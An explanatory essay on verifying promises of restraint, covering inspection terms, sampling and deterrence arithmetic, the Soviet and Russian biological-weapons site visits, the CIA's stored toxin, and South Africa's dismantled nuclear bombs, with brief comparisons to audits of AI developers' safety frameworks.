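# Checking declared restraint through inspections and site visits, from weapons bans to AI safety policies

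## What it means to check a promise not to do something

A declared restraint is a public statement by a government, company or other organisation that it will not do something, or will do it only under stated conditions. States have declared that they keep no biological weapons and do not torture prisoners. More recently, AI developers have declared that they will hold back certain systems until safeguards are in place. Outsiders have tried to check such statements through signed assurances, inspections, interviews and visiting teams. Much the same vocabulary and arithmetic apply whatever the subject.

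Governments that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germ or toxin weapons. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made a promise of similar form. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a system that reaches "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.

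The government's promise concerns things that would be hidden if they existed, but outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise because releases are public. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company as holding back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. Outsiders can see whether a model is available to the public, but not how staff use an unreleased model or whether a released model's safeguards are sufficient. The wording of the promise can also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so anyone checking the company's conduct has to establish which version applied at the time.

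OpenAI's document is a safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards. The developer names areas of concern (OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), sets thresholds within them, tests its models, and ties safeguards to each threshold. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a policy in May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates these frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use. It adds that they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, and that outside assessments of developers' compliance remain limited.

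### Why absence is hard to show

When a state promises to destroy 500 artillery shells, an observer can count them as they are destroyed. A promise not to do something is harder to check because it applies everywhere the promiser controls, for as long as the promise lasts. One confirmed violation is enough to show that the promise was broken, but inspectors who find none can say only that they saw no violation in the rooms they entered that day.

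Inspectors often would not recognise a violation if they saw one, because much of the equipment, material and knowledge behind a biological weapon also serves peaceful research. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, a primer on the biological weapons treaty, recalls a Dutch remark of 1992 that nobody should expect to find a building with a sign announcing a biological weapons centre. He expects evidence of a violation to fall, in many cases, far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments must make a political judgement on what inspectors collect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, acknowledges the same limit in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), which rules out absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead.

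Agreements usually supplement a promise not to act with promises to act, such as handing over a list of sites, keeping records, answering questions and admitting visitors. Outsiders can see whether a party does these things. Revill lists repeated refusals to answer requests for clarification, and patchy or missing annual reports, among the possible signs of non-compliance. He also warns that most such signs prove little on their own. A party that is keeping its promise may still miss a reporting deadline because the ministry responsible is badly run.

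### The terms

A written assurance is a signed promise to another party about future conduct. If there is no way to check it, it adds only a signature to what the promiser had already said, and perhaps some embarrassment if the promise is broken.

A declaration is the inspected party's own account of its sites, stocks, activities or systems. Inspectors can check whether it is correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party declared everything it should have. A state that accurately describes three laboratories but leaves out a fourth has filed a correct but incomplete declaration.

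Nuclear inspectors used to focus on the material and facilities that states declared. Then, according to the IAEA, undeclared material was found at undeclared locations in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to improve how it verified that states' declarations were complete, which led in 1997 to a model protocol giving inspectors more information and wider access.

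Auditors of AI developers face the same difficulty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the "completeness problem" of confirming that a company has shown its auditors every relevant system, training run and decision process. A developer keeps many versions of its models, including research prototypes, previews for partners, variants tuned for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors can find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

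A site visit is entry by outsiders to a place where the restrained activity would occur. What the visitors see depends a good deal on how much warning the host gets:

- For an announced visit, the host knows the date. Routine nuclear inspections carry at least 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere.
- For an unannounced visit, the host learns of it when the inspectors arrive. The IAEA may carry out a portion of its routine inspections in this way.
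- A visit on suspicion follows a specific doubt. The chemical weapons treaty allows "challenge inspections" for this purpose, although no state had used one by 2023, according to Revill.

Hosts have secrets unrelated to the promise, such as a manufacturing process or the layout of a guarded site. Managed access is entry under rules that protect those secrets while still letting inspectors check whether the promise is being kept. The host may shroud equipment, escort the visitors or black out parts of a record. Nuclear rules require that inspectors still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. An AI company might similarly let only part of the audit team read a document, on the premises and under a non-disclosure agreement.

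The last pair of terms concerns the standard the checker applies. A compliance review checks whether an organisation follows its own policy, while an adequacy review assesses whether the policy would be good enough if followed. Suppose a developer's policy requires testing each model for help with bioweapons before release, but sets the pass mark so loosely that every model passes. If the company ran every test, a compliance reviewer will correctly report that it followed its policy.

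This distinction already appears in company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to roughly annual outside reviews limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Homewood and colleagues warn that a compliance review can shrink to box-ticking if the commitment is loose enough to fit almost any conduct. AI developers also write their own standards. Arms inspectors are somewhat better placed, because a treaty fixes the standard before they arrive and the inspected state cannot amend it alone.

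### What a sample of visits can find

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they visit a sample. By Revill's figures, the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty spent $32.4 million of its 2023 budget on verification and inspections, which paid for 162 inspections of chemical plants, among other things. A short formula gives the chance that inspectors who visit only a sample of sites will find a violation.

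Let a list contain N sites, of which k are in violation, and let inspectors pick n of them at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible sets of visits, and C(N−k, n) of them contain only clean sites. Dividing gives the chance of missing every violation, so the chance of reaching at least one is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n).

The IAEA uses the same distribution, the hypergeometric, when it samples items such as cylinders of uranium. It commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. With a list of 200 sites the formula gives:

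| Sites in violation | Chance that 20 random visits reach one | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 41 |
| 5 | 41% | 74 |
| 1 | 10% | 180 |
| 1, missing from the list | 0% | no number is enough |

Sampling therefore works well for finding a practice that many sites share, but not for finding one secret workshop. If only one site on the list is in violation, the chance of finding it equals the share of sites that inspectors visit. Inspectors who visit 20 of 200 sites have a 10% chance, and they can't improve it by choosing the sites differently unless they have some hint of where to look.

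The bottom row matters most. Visits to listed sites test correctness, but they can't reveal a site that nobody listed. Checking completeness requires evidence from outside the list, such as satellite images, purchase records, or accounts from former staff. For an AI developer, records of computing hardware can provide this evidence, because a large training run uses a great deal of computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company that fails to account for its own computing use could either understand its own activities poorly or be trying to mislead.

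The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the 20 sites at random. If the host picks the sites, or can guess them, the chance of visiting one with a violation may be zero however many visits take place. Under one nuclear procedure, fuel plant operators send their operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. Operators therefore commit to an account before learning whether anyone will check it. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once so that a state cannot lend material from one plant to another and have it counted twice.

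Repeating the inspections helps, within limits. If inspectors draw a new random sample of 20 of the 200 sites every year, the chance of reaching a single violating site at least once rises from 10% in the first year to 41% over five years and 65% over ten. If they instead skip sites they have already visited, they can cover all 200 in a decade, but the violator can then move its work into a building they have already inspected.

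All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they reach. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and detection requires both. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they reach, the 66% in the table falls to about 40% and the 10% falls to 5%. Inspectors are less likely to recognise a violation if the host has advance notice and can remove evidence, or if the evidence fades by itself. If the traces of an activity last 30 days and inspectors come on one random day a year, they have about an 8% chance of arriving in time. Staff at an AI company can change a filter or a model's permissions in an afternoon, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

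### Two errors, and when detection deters

A checker can issue a false clean report, which clears a party that broke its promise, or make a false accusation against a party that kept it. Homewood and colleagues call a false clean report a "false positive", while in nuclear inspection it is called a non-detection, and a false accusation is called a false alarm. For a given amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one error makes the other more likely. Inspectors who demand overwhelming proof before accusing anyone will accuse few innocent parties but clear more guilty ones.

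More checks also produce more false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability of its statistical tests low, such as at 1%. If inspectors apply a 1% test once at each of 20 honest sites, the chance of at least one alarm is 18%, and at 200 honest sites it is 87%. Inspectors therefore have to investigate an alarm rather than treat it as proof of a violation, and the agency's staff normally try to resolve an anomaly with the state before they take it to the governing board.

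A false clean report can result from bad incentives or deception as well as from an unlucky sample. A reviewer may want to keep a large client, and Homewood and colleagues add that employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. A company may also lie, and Brundage and colleagues judge that audits at the lower of their four assurance levels can catch unintentional misstatements but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

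Inspection can also work before anyone finds anything, by making a violation a bad bet. Let p be the probability of detection, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating. In the simplest model, the risk of detection deters when

p × L > G.

With the 66% chance of detection from the table, a penalty of a little over one and a half times the gain is enough to deter cheating. At 10% it has to exceed ten times the gain, and if p is zero no penalty deters. When detection also takes away the cheat's gain, the condition eases to p × L > (1 − p) × G, which at 10% still requires a penalty of more than nine times the gain. Frequent false accusations weaken the incentive to keep the promise. If an honest party faces the same penalty with probability a, keeping the promise is the better choice only when (p − a) × L > G.

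Nobody can estimate these quantities very precisely. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations. Deterrence depends on the potential violator's own estimates of p and L. For states, the penalty can range from public criticism to economic sanctions to referral to the UN Security Council. Other governments must be willing to impose it even when, as Revill notes, doing so goes against their immediate political interests. A violator who expects them to hesitate will estimate L to be close to zero, however good the inspectors are.

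## Biological weapons: the American renunciation and the visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The government would stop developing and buying them, destroy its stocks and convert its plants to peaceful work. On 14 February 1970 the White House extended the promise to toxins, the poisons that living things make. No treaty yet required these steps, and foreign inspectors had no right to check them.

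The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, did not provide for inspectors either. Its members may consult one another about a suspicion or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. According to Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky's *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (1991), Washington had already concluded that giving up the weapons served its own interests, and it knew how long negotiating inspections would take. The Soviet Union preferred each state to rely on its own means of checking. Britain had suggested that the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of use. In *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Filippa Lentzos recounts that the two superpowers weakened the British draft.

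### The toxin in the CIA's storeroom

On 20 May 1975, about two months after the treaty took effect, Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault in one of the agency's own buildings. The CIA had originally wanted the toxin for suicide devices, and the pilot Gary Powers carried some over the Soviet Union in 1960, hidden in a silver dollar. The find led to public hearings before a Senate committee under Frank Church, published as *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976). Edward Schantz, a former Defense Department scientist, told the committee that the 11 grams were about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

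William Colby (1975), in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, said he had repeatedly ordered his staff to report past activities that might now look questionable. In late April 1975, an officer outside the project told managers about the CIA's work with the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. People who remembered the project believed the Army had destroyed the CIA's share of the stock in 1970, but investigators could find no record of this, so they searched the CIA's own laboratory stores. The retired head of the branch later said he had decided on his own to keep the toxin, because it had been so difficult and expensive to isolate that destroying it made no sense. Both he and the project officer said they had told nobody, not even their immediate superior.

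The senators wanted to know why nobody had carried out the president's order. Colby cited no written CIA instruction to destroy the stock. He relied on Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, and Thomas Karamessines, one of Helms's deputies, who both recalled clear instructions that the Army should destroy it. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* names Nathan Gordon as the man who moved the toxin into the storeroom, and Gordon told the Church Committee that he had never heard of such an instruction from either man. The president's order was in writing, but according to the committee's chief counsel, Helms had testified that it was too secret to show to lower-level CIA staff, even those who worked on biological warfare, so the people who had to carry it out may never have read it.

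A foreign inspector would very probably have missed the vault. A Pentagon adviser confirmed to the Church Committee that a Defense Department inventory of 17 February 1970, three days after the toxin announcement, did not include the 11 grams. An inspector checking the Army's stocks against that list could have accounted for every item without learning that the CIA had its own store. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project, and they wrote little down. Helms called the episode "an aberration". If his account is right, a mid-level official broke the president's promise while the CIA's leaders believed the agency had kept it.

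### Four Soviet institutes, January 1991

The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a far larger scale, and on orders from above rather than against them. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) is the main public source for what visitors saw there. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits described below. The British and American governments still kept the visit reports classified in 2002, so readers cannot check his account against them. He also wrote as an adviser to one of the governments involved.

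British and American intelligence had suspected a Soviet programme since the 1980s. In 1979 a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk had accidentally released anthrax spores. But it took a defector to move the politicians. Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at one of the secret institutes, reached Britain in late 1989, and President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher put his information to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit sites belonging to Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government had created in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. Visits in both directions followed:

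| Date | Visitors | Places |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsova and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and Swiftwater (United States) |
| November 1992 | American and British, as observers of a Russian inquiry | The Leningrad institute, by then in St Petersburg |
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
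| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk and Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer sites at Vigo and Groton; Plum Island (United States) |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool (Britain) |

Before the first visit, the two sides negotiated how long the team could stay, how many people it could bring, what it could record and where each site began and ended. Kelly writes that the Soviet authorities used the delay to clean up and prepare cover stories.

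The team chose the four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk it wanted to see the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers, where researchers study how germs behave as an airborne mist. The hosts refused, citing quarantine, a reason Kelly calls spurious. They also argued with the visitors over a chamber built for explosions. Kelly believes the hosts knew a closer look would produce damning evidence.

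At Koltsova, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, but senior officials promptly contradicted them. The officials could not properly explain why the institute had the virus. They also could not account for experiments on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a chamber where staff could disperse a virus by explosion.

Pasechnik had worked at the Leningrad institute. The hosts said its test chambers served agricultural projects and its enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. They also misrepresented their work on plague, especially how they produced the bacterium. Kelly describes no dispute at the fourth institute, in Chekhov, but concludes that all four worked on creating and improving biological weapons.

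The visitors had reached the right buildings, and in some cases the right rooms, but had little evidence that would convince a sceptic. They could not examine documents, they had no time to pursue the most important questions on the spot, and even taking samples caused a dispute.

Eleven months later a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the programme that Nixon ended. The team saw derelict weapons-filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled aerosol chambers at Fort Detrick and working outdoor test grids at Dugway. The Soviet side then claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed weapons capability. Kelly dismisses this claim as an attempt to match Western complaints and attributes the test grids to defensive work during the Gulf War. Still, old equipment does preserve some capability, and a visiting team that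 distrusted its hosts could not easily tell whether such equipment had been abandoned or kept for later use.

### The Trilateral Statement and the later visits

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and Kelly credits the visits in part for this admission. New reports from defectors that summer suggested that work was continuing at the St Petersburg institute. Britain and the United States protested, Yeltsin ordered an inquiry, and the three governments issued the Trilateral Statement on 14 September 1992.

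In it, Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. The three governments also planned six working groups on subjects including joint biological defence and exchanges of scientists. Only the visits to non-military sites took place.

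Visitors gave only 24 hours' notice and had to present a written statement of their concerns. A further agreement in May 1993 required hosts to give a briefing and provide staff who were authorized to discuss past work. It also limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access. Kelly doubts that the short notice achieved much in Russia, where the government ran the sites and had clearly prepared them. The visits came as more of a surprise to private companies in the United States.

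Yeltsin's inquiry into the St Petersburg institute met for four days in November 1992. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russian commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work. The foreign observers left frustrated by what they had seen and by how superficial the inquiry had been.

During the visits of 1993 and 1994, the parties disagreed about what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected, and the Russian side insisted that a site be defined by its legal boundaries rather than its physical ones. The visitors were entitled to only four sites, so they could enter a neighbouring organisation's building only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. At Pokrov, the hosts denied any connection between the institute and a related one.

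Even so, the visitors found large-scale production areas in hardened buildings at these three places, along with aerosol chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Some laboratories had much stricter containment than their current work needed. Kelly treats all this as evidence of biological activity after 1975, when the treaty was in force.

The team returned to Obolensk to look for signs of change. Russia dismantled some facilities and equipment there, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed to other uses. Kelly can't say how much of this the visits caused, because Russian institutes were also short of money and had commercial reasons to convert.

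The Russian visits of 1994 produced less. At Vigo, Indiana, the visitors saw a plant that the United States had equipped during the Second World War to ferment anthrax and fill weapons. Its 1940s machinery was now in ruins. They asked to see Evans Medical in Liverpool because they suspected it of making anthrax, but the company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With government advisers at hand, it answered the visitors' requests comfortably and, in Kelly's judgement, showed that it had never done anything the treaty forbids. Kelly uses this visit as evidence that an honest site can clear itself, but his own government hosted it.

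### Why the process stopped

Russia never let the visitors into its military biological sites, and this mattered more than anything they saw elsewhere. According to Kelly, Biopreparat was only the periphery of the programme, supplying expertise and respectability to a military core that was still hidden in 2002. In April 1994 the three governments met in London to discuss military access and a set of "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree its objectives beforehand. At the same meeting Britain and the United States handed over confidential accounts of their own past programmes. Russia did not, and the presentation it gave in Moscow that October fell well short of what Britain and the United States expected.

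Reciprocity had also changed the purpose of the visits. Gorbachev's invitation asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to visit Western sites. Kelly believes this drew attention away from Russia and gave Moscow a chance to make accusations of its own. He concedes that it also kept the visits going, since Russian directors who had to open secret laboratories to foreigners could at least point out that Western sites were being opened too.

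American companies objected as well. The drug maker Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to expose anything valuable, but the dispute alarmed the whole industry. He counts the reaction of Pfizer and the industry's trade association among the reasons the United States refused in 2001 to accept inspections under the treaty.

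By the mid-1990s the three governments had other matters to discuss that looked easier to settle. They could not agree on access to sites in third countries, including the other former Soviet republics. The last step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, in April 1996. Christopher never answered it, so Russia's obstruction was not the only reason the process ended.

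Although the visitors found no conclusive proof of a violation, Kelly calls the process "a significant achievement" because it confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites visited and provided evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. He also writes that it "failed dramatically", since Russia refused to account fully for its past programme and the visitors could not determine whether it was currently complying.

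The visitors' findings depended on inside information. Pasechnik had told them what lay behind particular doors, so they could check his account against the building. A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had helped host the 1991 visits. After reaching the United States, he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. The visitors could not check any such account against the military sites, and Russia did not volunteer the kind of full account that South Africa gave of its nuclear weapons in the same years.

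### Equipment with two uses

The milling machines in Leningrad might have looked exactly the same if they really had ground salt. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and defensive researchers also have reasons to study germs in the air. The treaty bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends, so the same flask may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what it is for. Hunger and Zmorzynska (2011), in *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC*, conclude that an inspector has to establish why the equipment is there.

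Measuring quantities is less useful for checking a ban on biological weapons than one on chemical weapons. Under the chemical weapons treaty, some plants are open to inspection once they handle 200 tonnes of certain industrial chemicals. Lentzos argues that methods based on accounting for material don't carry over to biology, because germs multiply and a small stock can become a large one. She cites a British government paper according to which biological compliance depends more on "transparency, insight and candour" than on counting fermenters.

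Invented figures show why candour matters so much. Suppose inspectors start with a 50% probability that a laboratory makes weapons, and that 90% of weapons laboratories have an aerosol chamber but so do 60% of honest laboratories doing defensive research. Seeing a chamber raises the probability of a weapons programme only to 60%. Now suppose the staff give an explanation that does not fit the equipment, and that half of weapons laboratories would do this but only 5% of honest ones. If the two observations are independent, the probability rises to about 94%. The visitors to Leningrad and Koltsova learned largely from explanations of this kind.

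The weakness is that the 5% is a matter of judgement. Honest scientists can also be evasive, because they are protecting a trade secret or fear their own ministry. Kelly acknowledges that Western analysts interpreted the visitors' observations in light of other intelligence and politics, and disagreed widely about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or finished. He adds that hosts who abuse managed access arouse suspicion, since how visitors interpret a locked door depends on how much they believe the hosts about everything else.

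### VEREX and the argument over routine visits

While the three governments were negotiating over Russian laboratories, the treaty's wider membership was studying whether compliance could be verified. In September 1991 it created a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine only the scientific and technical aspects of the question. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and considered 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and declarations to on-site interviews, sampling and medical examinations. It judged each measure by what information it would provide, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, how much money it would cost, and how far it would expose commercial secrets.

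VEREX's *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some measures could do more together than separately, for example when inspectors can compare what they see with a declaration. The experts also considered two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments involved reported that they had given access without compromising commercial secrets. The trials could therefore show that a visit need not leak secrets, which was Pfizer's worry. They could not resolve Washington's doubt that a visit would catch a cheat, because the hosts were cooperative and had nothing to hide.

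*The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) makes the fuller case for regular visits that need no accusation. Graham Pearson, of the University of Bradford, argued that repeated visits and declarations would build up a picture of normal biological work in each country, making anything odd easier to notice. Many biological plants already admitted health and safety inspectors. Chemical inspections offered a further precedent, because a state that wanted to cheat could no longer be confident of using its declared plants and might have to move elsewhere. Kelly's experience supports the argument for learning what normal work looks like. The team of January 1991 had to interpret each laboratory in a short visit, with Pasechnik's account and other intelligence as its baseline. Years of routine visits would have supplied a better baseline, although visits to declared plants would not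 have reached the CIA's vault.

American officials doubted the project from the start. In 1991 their ambassador told the other members that the treaty was "not effectively verifiable" and that his government knew of no way to make it so. When the members met in 1994 to consider the VEREX findings, they treated the findings as proof that verification was feasible in 20 of 25 national statements, according to Hunger and Zmorzynska, although China and India were among those that disagreed. By then the United States supported negotiating legally binding measures but avoided the word "verification".

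The negotiations lasted from 1995 until 2001. That July the United States rejected both the draft protocol and the negotiating format. Few governments had expected the second rejection, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. In December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, reports that delegates generally believed the Americans meant to derail the meeting. Earlier in the conference the Americans had publicly accused several states of running weapons programmes. Some delegates suspected that the accusations were meant to divert attention from the rejected protocol, and perhaps to avoid questions about American biodefence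 work.

The American objection still has force, whatever the motive. Kelly wanted inspections, but he expected that no procedure then available could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. He and the American officials disagreed about what to do with an imperfect check. Inspections will disappoint a state that demands proof, but they may be well worth having for one that mainly wants more information. The VEREX experts promised only more information, and a government worried about a hidden Russian arsenal could reasonably reply that it already had intelligence agencies to gather it.

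The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members have had to rely on consultation. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban territory, and members heard the complaint at a formal meeting. Lentzos writes that most delegations were satisfied with the process, although it ended without a verdict.

In 2022, after a 20-year gap, members resumed formal discussion of verification by agreeing to set up a working group for 2023 to 2026. Revill notes that the group's members began without a shared definition of verification. Several of them also wanted a clearer definition of a biological weapon, according to an article published by IDSA (2023), an Indian defence research institute. One option is to keep the general ban and add a list of agents to guide inspectors, like the lists in the chemical treaty. The VEREX experts had already found that many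 measures would need such a list and that it would be hard to draw up.

Some tools have improved since then, and commercial satellites can now show details as small as about 30 centimetres. Money and political agreement are harder to obtain. In the 1990s negotiators envisaged an organisation of about 250 people that would make 100 visits and inspections a year on an annual budget of $30 million, or about $53 million in 2023 prices. In 2023 the treaty's support unit had four people, and the unit and all the year's meetings together cost about $2.1 million.

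## South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons

South Africa built and dismantled six nuclear bombs in secret. It disclosed them only in March 1993, when it invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that they no longer existed. The agency's inspectors got far more cooperation than the visitors Russia kept out of its military biological sites. But the inspectors had not seen any of the bombs being dismantled, and South Africa had already destroyed most of the programme's documents.

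### Dismantling first, disclosure later

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how to get rid of the bombs. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, says the threat on South Africa's borders had eased and the weapons could have become a liability. On 26 February 1990 de Klerk ordered staff to dismantle the six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh, melt down the highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in each bomb, and return it to the corporation. Work began that July, and de Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit it.

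On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The last of the uranium from the bombs reached the corporation on the night of 5 September, ten days before the country's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. The government still did not mention the bombs. Stumpf argues that it had no duty to, because a state's obligations under the treaty begin only when it joins.

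South Africa's first inventory, submitted that October, listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium without giving its purpose. Outside observers correctly guessed the purpose, Robert Kelley writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). Kelley was the American weapons engineer on the inspection team, not David Kelly, the microbiologist who visited the Soviet laboratories. The IAEA's member states had already asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), Olli Heinonen links their request to long-standing claims that South Africa had a weapons programme.

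Inspections began in November 1991 and went on for 16 months before de Klerk disclosed the programme. On 17 March 1993 he ordered staff to destroy its documents. They finished on 23 March, and he told Parliament about the bombs the next day.

### What the inspectors missed in 1992

South Africa had not told the first inspectors who checked its inventory that it had once had nuclear weapons. In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency reported no evidence that the lists of sites and material were incomplete. Its inspectors had visited every place they asked to see.

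One of those places was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert that the team asked to visit after receiving outside information. The inspectors found a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on its floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. As far as anyone has established, no test had taken place, but South Africa had sunk two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests. Stumpf later wrote that one of the shafts had been under a corrugated iron shed since 1987, so it was probably beneath the building the inspectors saw.

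At Pelindaba, the main nuclear site, the hosts described the abandoned Building 5000 as a former laboratory of the reactor development group. Thomas Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, thinks early weapons work probably took place there. The hosts also mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay, and the agency learned in 1993 that its planners had wanted it to be able to make plutonium and tritium for weapons.

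South Africa already had a stated policy of full transparency at the time. In practice, it opened any door the inspectors asked it to open but did not tell them what the rooms had been used for. The 1992 team walked through parts of a weapons programme without finding evidence of one, although later checks supported its conclusions about the inventory it had been asked to verify.

### The material balance

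After the disclosure, the most serious possibility was that South Africa had kept some bomb uranium back. Casings and drawings are much easier to replace than highly enriched uranium. Inspectors look for missing material with a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result is zero unless someone has removed material. Real measurements have errors. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg, ships 60 kg and has 78 kg left. It should have 80 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. Suppose also that each stock measurement has a standard error of 1 kg and each transfer measurement one of 0.5 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is

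√(1² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.6 kg.

Inspectors commonly allow two standard errors either way, which here is about 3.2 kg. The missing 2 kg could easily be measurement error, but the records would look the same if someone had stolen it.

Uranium is harder to account for in an enrichment plant than in a storage site. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The plant separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. Inspectors compare the uranium-235 that went in with the total in the product and tails.

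South Africa's operators had measured their enriched uranium carefully, but they considered the tails almost worthless and had no formal programme for measuring them accurately. The tails sat in layers in hundreds of cylinders, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group, calculated how much this mattered. The tails weighed 370,643 kg and averaged 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points:

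- Uranium-235 in the tails: 370,643 × 0.00456 ≈ 1,690 kg
- Standard error: 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg
- Two standard errors: about 526 kg

Cochran estimated that the plant should have produced highly enriched uranium containing about 758 kg of uranium-235. The estimate had an error of 526 kg either way, so the true amount could have been anything from about 230 kg to nearly 1,300 kg.

South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of 526 kg, and Cochran inferred that the stock was 88 to 105 kg short of what the balance predicted. That is well within the measurement error, but it is roughly enough for two bombs of the South African type. Cochran's upper figure for one bomb was 60 kg of 90% enriched uranium. To rule out a shortfall of that size, the operators would have needed to know the concentration of the tails about ten times more precisely. Cochran wanted someone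 to measure the tails again, though he warned that better measurements could widen the gap as easily as close it.

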